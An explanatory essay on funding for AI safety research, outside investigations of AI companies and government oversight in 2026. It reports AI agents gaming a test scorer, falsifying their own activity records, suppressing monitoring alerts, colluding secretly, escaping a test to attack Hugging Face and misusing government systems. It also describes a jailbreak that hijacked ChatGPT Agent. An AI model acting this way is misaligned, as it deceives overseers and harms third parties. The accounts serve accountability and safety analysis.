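At that rate, Anthropic would spend as much as the whole AI Safety Fund in about two hours, and as much as the whole Alignment Project in about seven. The actual payments will vary over time, and some of the computing power will go to Anthropic's own safety research. But given these figures, it is hard to argue that the companies cannot afford to give more.

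Whether researchers could use more money is a separate matter. Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its impact. The Alignment Project's figures allow a rough check. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the same rate would have cost about

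41 × £450,000 ≈ £18 million.

Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject many of the 41. Still, the 41 had beaten more than 700 others, and a single company could easily have paid for all of them. The shortage of people is a better reason for companies to fund training and long fellowships than to hold back.

### What citation data can show

Nobody has yet measured how company money affects conclusions in AI safety research. The closest large study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025), covers AI research in general. It uses 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, about 1.8 million citations in those papers and 2.3 million citations to them. It identifies each paper's funders mainly from the acknowledgements.

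The share of papers with industry funding grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers suspect it fell because companies had begun to publish more of their work on their own websites and in other outlets. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

The paper also makes a more dramatic comparison, in which 12% of industry-funded papers are highly cited but only 4% of those with other funding are. This is misleading because the threshold for "highly cited" differs between the two groups. Each group's threshold is a version of its h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers needed at least 570 citations to count as highly cited, while the others needed at least 893. The second group contains five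 times as many papers, which tends to raise its h-index and therefore its threshold. The medians are a fairer comparison, and they still favour industry.

Funding explains little about which papers become popular. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is

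0.133² ≈ 1.8%.

Companies may also fund people who were already successful, or topics that were already fashionable.

Industry-funded research was also found to be "insular", but judged by citations it is less so than other research. Papers with industry funding cited other such papers about two percentage points more than average, while papers with public funding, and papers with no funding, had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

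The data stop in 2022, before either of the pooled funds existed, because the researchers' copy of the database had nothing later for some conferences. The sample also lacks NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which was not in the database. Citations cannot show whether a paper is right or whether its funder liked the result.

Repeating the study with newer papers would not solve all of this, because pooled funds make company money harder to trace. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant will probably thank the UK AI Security Institute, so a program that reads acknowledgements would count the paper as publicly funded even if OpenAI had paid for it. A better study would start from the funds' own lists of grants, record who paid for each one, and compare what the different groups concluded about the same question. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have already published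 their lists of grantees, so the main missing information is who paid for each grant.

### Philanthropy and the price of AI shares

One objection to relying on philanthropy to keep researchers independent of AI companies is that much of this money will soon come from the same companies' shares. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, Fortune's Seth Fiegerman and Bloomberg reported. OpenAI was also planning to list. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors who spent a tenth of these assets each year would give away about $40 billion a year.

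Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is an investment whose value depends on the price of something else. The comparison is good, but it combines two problems, one more serious than the other.

This money could disappear if a serious AI accident made share prices collapse, just when the public most needed independent research. But even if the new assets lost half their value, a tenth of them would still be $18.5 billion a year. If donors gave 5% of that to AI safety, they would be giving more than $900 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A charity with a year or two of money in reserve could survive such a fall, but one that had hired on the assumption that prices would keep rising might not.

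The other problem is that donors may not want some research to succeed. A donor who owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company might be asked to pay $10 million for a study that could lead to strict regulation. If the study lowered the share price by 3%, the donor would lose $30 million, three times the grant. Many donors would pay anyway, because they care more about safety than about a small part of their fortune. But a foundation that depended on donors with such shareholdings might learn to propose other studies first.

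Selling the shares would remove most of this conflict, and a stock market listing makes that easier. Foundations could also publish how much of their wealth, and of their main donors' wealth, is in AI companies. Coefficient Giving is in a better position than a foundation funded only by AI shares, because most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. They make it less dependent on one family, though perhaps more dependent on AI wealth if many of them work at Anthropic, whose executives are said to favour Coefficient Giving.

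Redwood Research offers some evidence that philanthropy can fund scrutiny that AI companies don't welcome. Coefficient Giving helped to start it, and in 2026 it was one of two organisations that examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Berger told Smith that an organisation like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". But this was an easy case for the funder, because its money came from elsewhere and its admirers include executives at OpenAI's main rival. The evidence would be stronger if a group that depended on donations from Anthropic's staff published something that badly damaged Anthropic.

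### A compulsory or pooled fund

A government could make AI companies pay for outside safety research, so that funding didn't depend on generosity or share prices. It could tax advanced processors, as Jones suggests, or charge a levy on what the largest developers spend on computing. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's average computing spending of $47 billion a year would raise $47 million, more than the Alignment Project has raised from all its donors. Unlike a voluntary fund, a compulsory charge would not let a company save money by leaving the others to pay.

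Some of the money could pay for assessments of particular models as well as for general research. An assessor hired by a developer could lose future contracts if it writes a harsh report. A firm that earns $2 million of its $2.5 million income from one developer could lose 80% of its income this way. If developers instead paid into a common pool, and an independent body chose the assessor for each model, a developer unhappy with a report could not move its fee to another assessor. The body could also send a different assessor the following year to check the findings.

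The assessors' independence would depend largely on who ran the pool. If the companies' own association ran it, as it has the AI Safety Fund since 2025, assessors would still have to worry about displeasing the companies. A government department would be more independent of the industry, but ministers might cut the budget or steer work away from embarrassing subjects. A board would be harder to pressure if neither the companies nor the government could dismiss it and its budget were fixed for several years.

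A levy also has drawbacks. Its income would rise and fall with the AI industry, much as philanthropic money does, so the fund would need reserves. Officials who relied on this income might become reluctant to support rules that slowed the industry's growth. A flat charge would provide steadier income but burden small developers more. The levy would require a law, and companies could move some computing abroad to avoid it unless several governments acted together.

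With enough money, outside assessors can hire good people and rent chips, but they still can't study a model that the developer has not released, or see the records of what it did inside the company, unless the developer gives them access. A law that made companies pay into a fund would have to require this access as well, or the assessors could study only what the companies chose to show them.

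## Outside investigators inside an AI company: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, took part. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices. The researchers learned much that OpenAI had not made public, but the company set the dates they could examine and could remove private information from their report.

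### The terms of access

METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, called for independent investigations after the attack, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR, according to The Decoder. They agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR employees did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, a philanthropically funded non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could and could not do.

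| Matter | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, in three visits | Time to read most of the material themselves |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Related incidents from May onwards, and later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, mainly about what the agents did and why | How training produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, how well OpenAI responded |
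| Data | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000 | The unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | A final say over other non-public information, and more than 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning |

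METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its free use of GPT-5.6 Sol was worth almost as much as an average grant from the AI Safety Fund. The investigators needed the model because they could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Three people working 12-hour days for six days had 216 hours in total. A transcript of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 750,000 words long and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, and many were several times longer.

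Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the permitted way. Anyone who runs such a test needs to know this. But the finding also suits OpenAI, much as research on inactivity suited Coca-Cola, because it draws attention to the test while the company's training and supervision stay outside the investigation's scope.

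The limits on dates and questions excluded some of the most important parts of the story. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and a security alert led another team to related activity on 27 June. The investigators could not examine why these discoveries failed to prevent an attack in July, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

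### How the access grew

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts the company selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data were.

OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August, mostly to work with the same data. This time they took random messages from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. They found that the transcripts they had contained only a minority of the activity connected with the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back again and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

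On the third visit, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data. If the data had in fact lacked the agents behind 5% of messages, the chance of missing no more than one in the sample would have been

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 4%.

The result therefore supports their claim that agents in the final dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts were missing a small part.

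The findings changed considerably on the third visit, when the investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. OpenAI deserves credit for offering the extra data, which gave the investigators more to criticise. But it had no obligation to do so, and if it had stopped after the first visit, the report would have been based on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

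### What the investigators found

By 10 August OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had used a secret message board throughout May and June to share ways of cheating, and that staff had failed to notice for weeks (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The outside report and OpenAI's own both appeared on 26 August. The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, and many details in OpenAI's were already public (Fortune, 2026).

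Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period studied. Some coordinated the work of others, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the group useful information. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. The investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

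Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face had said that its evidence pointed to an attempt to get the answers to the test. Hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, and the falsification seemed intended to trick the scorer, not people. But larger or subtler falsification would have been harder to detect. Anyone who investigates AI agents using records the agents can alter has this problem, even if the company is completely open.

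In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's report, unlike the outside report, had mostly confirmed what people already knew. This comparison somewhat understates OpenAI's contribution, since the company supplied all the private data. It may also understate the outsiders' contribution, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their assessment informed the company's analysis.

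### Whether the investigation was independent

Jackson and Ford praised OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders, but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". *The New York Times* reported similar criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit. She argued that AI companies often ignore safety practices from other industries. Outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, she said, even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect, so they can get access to AI systems too.

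Wijk and colleagues reply that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still investigating. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent. But Cotra wrote after publication that people should not have to rely on companies to volunteer this kind of access. These positions are compatible, since research done at a company's invitation can be good even if oversight should not depend on such invitations.

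OpenAI's power over the text is harder to defend than its choice of investigators. Between 2 and 24 August it sent four rounds of comments or redactions. It removed information, and its feedback led the investigators to correct errors and change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Their private report to OpenAI had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. Because of the limit of 30 quotations, they had to paraphrase some of the rest, and they marked the paraphrases.

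The investigators' main protection was a statement on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This gave OpenAI a reason to limit its redactions, because removing something important could have led to an embarrassing notice at the top of the report. The noted redactions include details of how the main model was trained and used. Readers know these details are missing but cannot judge how much they matter.

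The statement depends on the investigators' willingness to complain, and they are unusually frank about the pressure on them. They write in a footnote that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. A critic can reasonably take this as evidence that dependence on access influenced the report. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues want this kind of disclosure from academics who work with social media companies, and an investigator who disclosed nothing might have felt the same pressure.

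In its 2020 election project, Meta gave academics the final say over the text but not the raw data. OpenAI gave outsiders raw transcripts and let them run their own analyses, but kept more control than Meta did over what they could publish. One agreement could give outsiders both the raw data and the final say over the text. OpenAI could also have published its objections alongside the report, as the original researchers were free to do in the Six Cities reanalysis.

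Some redactions would still be necessary. For example, the investigators left out the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the attack. A neutral person with access to the full draft could decide which passages would expose a victim or a real trade secret, and which would only embarrass the company.

Better terms would not have solved every problem. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, although that model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this could weaken the findings. The model made errors that they were slow to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to explain that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied,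 but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would have given them an independent check.

Other critics object to the investigators rather than the terms. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes complaints that some outside evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. An evaluator can be independent of a company and still share assumptions with its own funders and friends. Letting several organisations with different backgrounds study the same data would help, and would make it harder for a company to choose a sympathetic evaluator.

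### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had negotiated with OpenAI before. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, see the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

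Under those terms, a company could stop METR from publishing an internal log that showed a weakness in the company's monitoring, but not from concluding that the monitoring was weak. Readers would have to take that conclusion partly on trust. OpenAI's right in the Hugging Face investigation was formally broader. It could redact any non-public information, which could include conclusions that investigators drew from private transcripts. Wijk and colleagues do not report that OpenAI redacted any such conclusions.

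The Frontier Risk Report also addressed some questions that the later investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded. It covered what harmful actions agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. The later investigators could not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

A company may find it easier to accept a broad inquiry before anything has gone wrong, and alongside three competitors, than during a crisis of its own. That is a good reason for the companies to agree in advance on who would investigate an incident, what data they would preserve and who would rule on redactions. A company that then refused access after an accident would be breaking a public promise.

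### Incidents that came to light in other ways

The Hugging Face attack was part of a larger problem. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, searched the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. The Next Web reports that they were neither following a tip nor auditing OpenAI. A group of researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers to OpenAI's agents, which had used the site in May to share ways of cheating.

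OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Later that month the company introduced a framework for disclosing incidents and published six more (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

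Outside discovery affects a company's reasons to be open. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and that being caught hiding it would cost $40 million. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding it, hiding it has an expected cost of

0.1 × $40 million = $4 million,

so a company that considered only money would keep quiet. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost rises to $16 million and disclosure is cheaper. The attack on Hugging Face was never a likely secret, because the victim had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The wiki incident might have remained one if nobody had gone looking.

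### California's lawsuit

Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's claim that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and deceived people about safety. Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

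The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and it wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to

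80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. But the orders and the claim on profits are probably the greater threat.

Disclosure seems to have made the complaint easier to write. The complaint uses OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, and its figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the outside investigators' estimate. A company's lawyers might conclude from this that openness is dangerous.

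Disclosure may not have caused the lawsuit, because Bonta had other reasons to act. He had helped to clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement that required the company to make security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been involved "since the start". Hugging Face could have described the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing. Silence might also have made OpenAI's position worse, since one of Bonta's main complaints is that the company disclosed too little.

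Fifteen states have also demanded more information from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If prosecutors want companies to keep inviting outsiders in, they could promise lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and investigates openly, excluding crimes and accidents as aviation's waiver does.

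### Safe harbours for researchers without an invitation

Von Arx and Byrd could look for agents on public websites without OpenAI's help. Researchers who want to test a model directly usually need an account, and a company's terms may forbid the tests they need to run, such as trying to get the model to ignore its safeguards. The company could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. X's lawsuit against a campaign group that studied hate speech shows a technology company may be willing to go to court over unwelcome research.

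In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, avoid harming anyone and report dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from bans, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them. Technical protection matters because most researchers will never be sued, but an automatic ban can end a study.

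By then, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had adopted parts of this. They rewarded people for reporting flaws, and some promised legal protection. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That makes the protection weakest when a researcher has found something embarrassing to the company, which is when they need it most. An independent panel could make the decision instead, or a law could define good faith and let courts apply it.

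Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A safe harbour could require people to register before they attempt the most dangerous tests, and could exclude anyone who steals data or publishes working instructions for an attack.

Even a generous safe harbour covers only models that outsiders can already use. OpenAI never released the model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and has since shut it down and restricted access to it. Researchers fully protected from lawsuits and bans would still have needed OpenAI's permission to study it.

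## AI companies and governments: model tests, incident reports and audits

Governments can pass laws to get the access that outside researchers have to request, but until recently they mostly relied on requests too. The leading American AI companies let US and British officials test some models before release, and the companies share some warnings with one another. California and the European Union now also require them to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

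### What only the companies know

Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale, but by then criminals can use it too. A government that wants to warn hospitals or power companies about a model's hacking capabilities therefore needs to hear from the developer earlier. The developer may also be the only one to notice the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief can copy them without removing the original. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards has no reason to tell the authorities, but the attempt may show up in the company's logs.

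Near misses can be just as hard to see from outside the company. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the department processed none of them and that the model did not hack the department's systems. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Both agencies already had the messages, but a clerk who sees one odd form cannot easily tell an AI test from ordinary fraud, and it was Anthropic's own records that showed the messages came from its models.

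### Testing before release

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after launch. That autumn the US institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. Their published results covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and showed that jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's restrictions) usually worked.

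Besides early access, testers need more access than ordinary users have. Someone with an ordinary account sees only what the safeguards let through and cannot tell whether a failed attack nearly succeeded. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, to models that do not refuse requests, and to the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded to some of them by changing its software, enforcement rules or filters.

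The US institute's clearest success involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the institute's testers early access so that they could learn how the product worked, and the testers attacked it after its release in July 2025. They found two software flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit because of other protections. The testers got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

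Customers were already using ChatGPT Agent by then, which is a good reason to let testers keep their access after a launch. The public knows about this case because OpenAI chose to describe it. A company has less reason to publicise a test whose findings it ignored, so published cases probably make testing look more effective than it is.

A clean result has limits too. Suppose that testers try 1,000 jailbreaks of a certain kind and none works. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no success would be

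(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%,

so the testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If people later made a million such attempts, 3,000 could still succeed. Testers with a few days cannot rule out rare failures, and the calculation assumes that real attackers will be no cleverer than they were.

Neither institute can stop a release. The British one says it is not a regulator and that developers remain responsible for their own decisions. It also cannot insist on seeing a model before release. *Time* magazine reported in 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

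President Trump made early access more formal with an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, so a model could do well on them and still be dangerous in other ways. The White House had not published the framework by September, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

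American officials also asked for US agencies to test models before Britain's institute does. A government has a fair claim to hear first about companies based in its country. But a second tester is most useful when it has enough time to find something the first one missed, and if testers have 30 days before a launch and the Americans use 20, the British have ten left.

### Whether the American tester is independent

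The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

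In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) stated that three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that staff who are closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. The centre could use the money, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

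More money would improve the centre's testing but would not make it independent. The administration has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. He also chairs the task force that is supposed to hear about the technology's dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission once had a similar dual role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought it favoured promotion over regulation.

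The best evidence of the centre's independence would be a published result that embarrassed the White House or a favoured company. The centre no longer provides such evidence because it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. There may be a good reason to withhold some results, such as instructions for an attack, but that hardly justifies withholding them all. The Health Effects Institute has kept the trust of car makers and their regulator partly by publishing findings that one or the other disliked.

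A company may honestly report a danger to the centre without the public learning anything about it. Britain's institute offers a partial check because it answers to a different government. But it also depends on the companies for access, and ministers who want those companies to invest have reason to avoid criticising them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

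- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

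The design is sensible and resembles how banks check their own risk-taking. An engineer who wants to launch a model must satisfy colleagues in a different role, and directors can hear from an auditor the engineer did not appoint. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The original text set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

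| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

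A company only has to hire the auditor by the deadline. There is no set date for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, then release several models before anyone reports on its controls.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to settle the minimum standards that auditors need to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so one with undemanding standards could pass more easily than one with stricter standards. In accounting, auditors judge every company's books against common rules, so investors can compare the results. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this problem.

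The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, a conflict of interest that a pooled fund would avoid. It would help if auditors had fixed contracts of several years, a right to publish at least a summary of their findings, and a duty to tell the government about any serious weakness that the company refuses to fix. They would also need access to models that the company uses only internally. METR had such access for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, so the companies cannot easily call it impractical.

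Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump has defended self-policing by saying that AI models are complex and hard for outsiders to get into. That is a better argument for giving outsiders access than for doing without them, since governments already inspect nuclear reactors and aircraft, which are also complex.

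### An order without a penalty

The administration sounded much stricter ten days after the accord, when it responded to an incident at Anthropic. The company had discovered its models' "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems in late September and disclosed it on 8 and 9 October. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton chairs, replied that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

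However, the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It referred to the companies' "obligations", but the accord they had signed was voluntary. It also did not define an incident, beyond saying that incidents involve the companies' models. Models make mistakes millions of times a day, so a company that took the order literally would overwhelm the government with trivial reports, and a company that wanted to keep quiet could interpret it narrowly.

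The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

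Michael's involvement has advantages because the Defense Department has people who understand cyberattacks and can keep secrets. But the department also buys AI systems, and earlier in 2026 it fell out publicly with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. A company might hesitate to admit errors to a customer it is in dispute with. The Federal Aviation Administration faced a milder version of this problem in 1975 and solved it by having NASA collect pilots' reports.

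### Sharing between rivals

Some warnings are more useful to another AI company than to a government official. If a jailbreak works on one company's model, a similar one may work on rival models, and engineers at those companies can block it the same day. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share such information. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

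In the best-known reported use of the Forum, described by Bloomberg in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect Chinese developers who trained their own models on the answers of American ones. This is a safety concern because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also threatens the companies' business, so they would have wanted to stop it anyway, and the case is little evidence of whether they would share information that made their own products look bad.

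Competition law forbids rivals to agree to fix prices or limit what they sell, and Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was limiting what AI companies shared. Much of this uncertainty seems avoidable for technical warnings. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, because such information is very different from information about prices.

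An agreement to delay a dangerous model would be legally riskier. Suppose three companies each find that their next model can design a pathogen, and none wants to wait while the others sell. A promise by all three to wait six months might be good for the public, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to restrict supply. Some developers have called for slower development, and they may need a government's permission to arrange it among themselves. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. His presence at the companies' meetings may reassure them, but it would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

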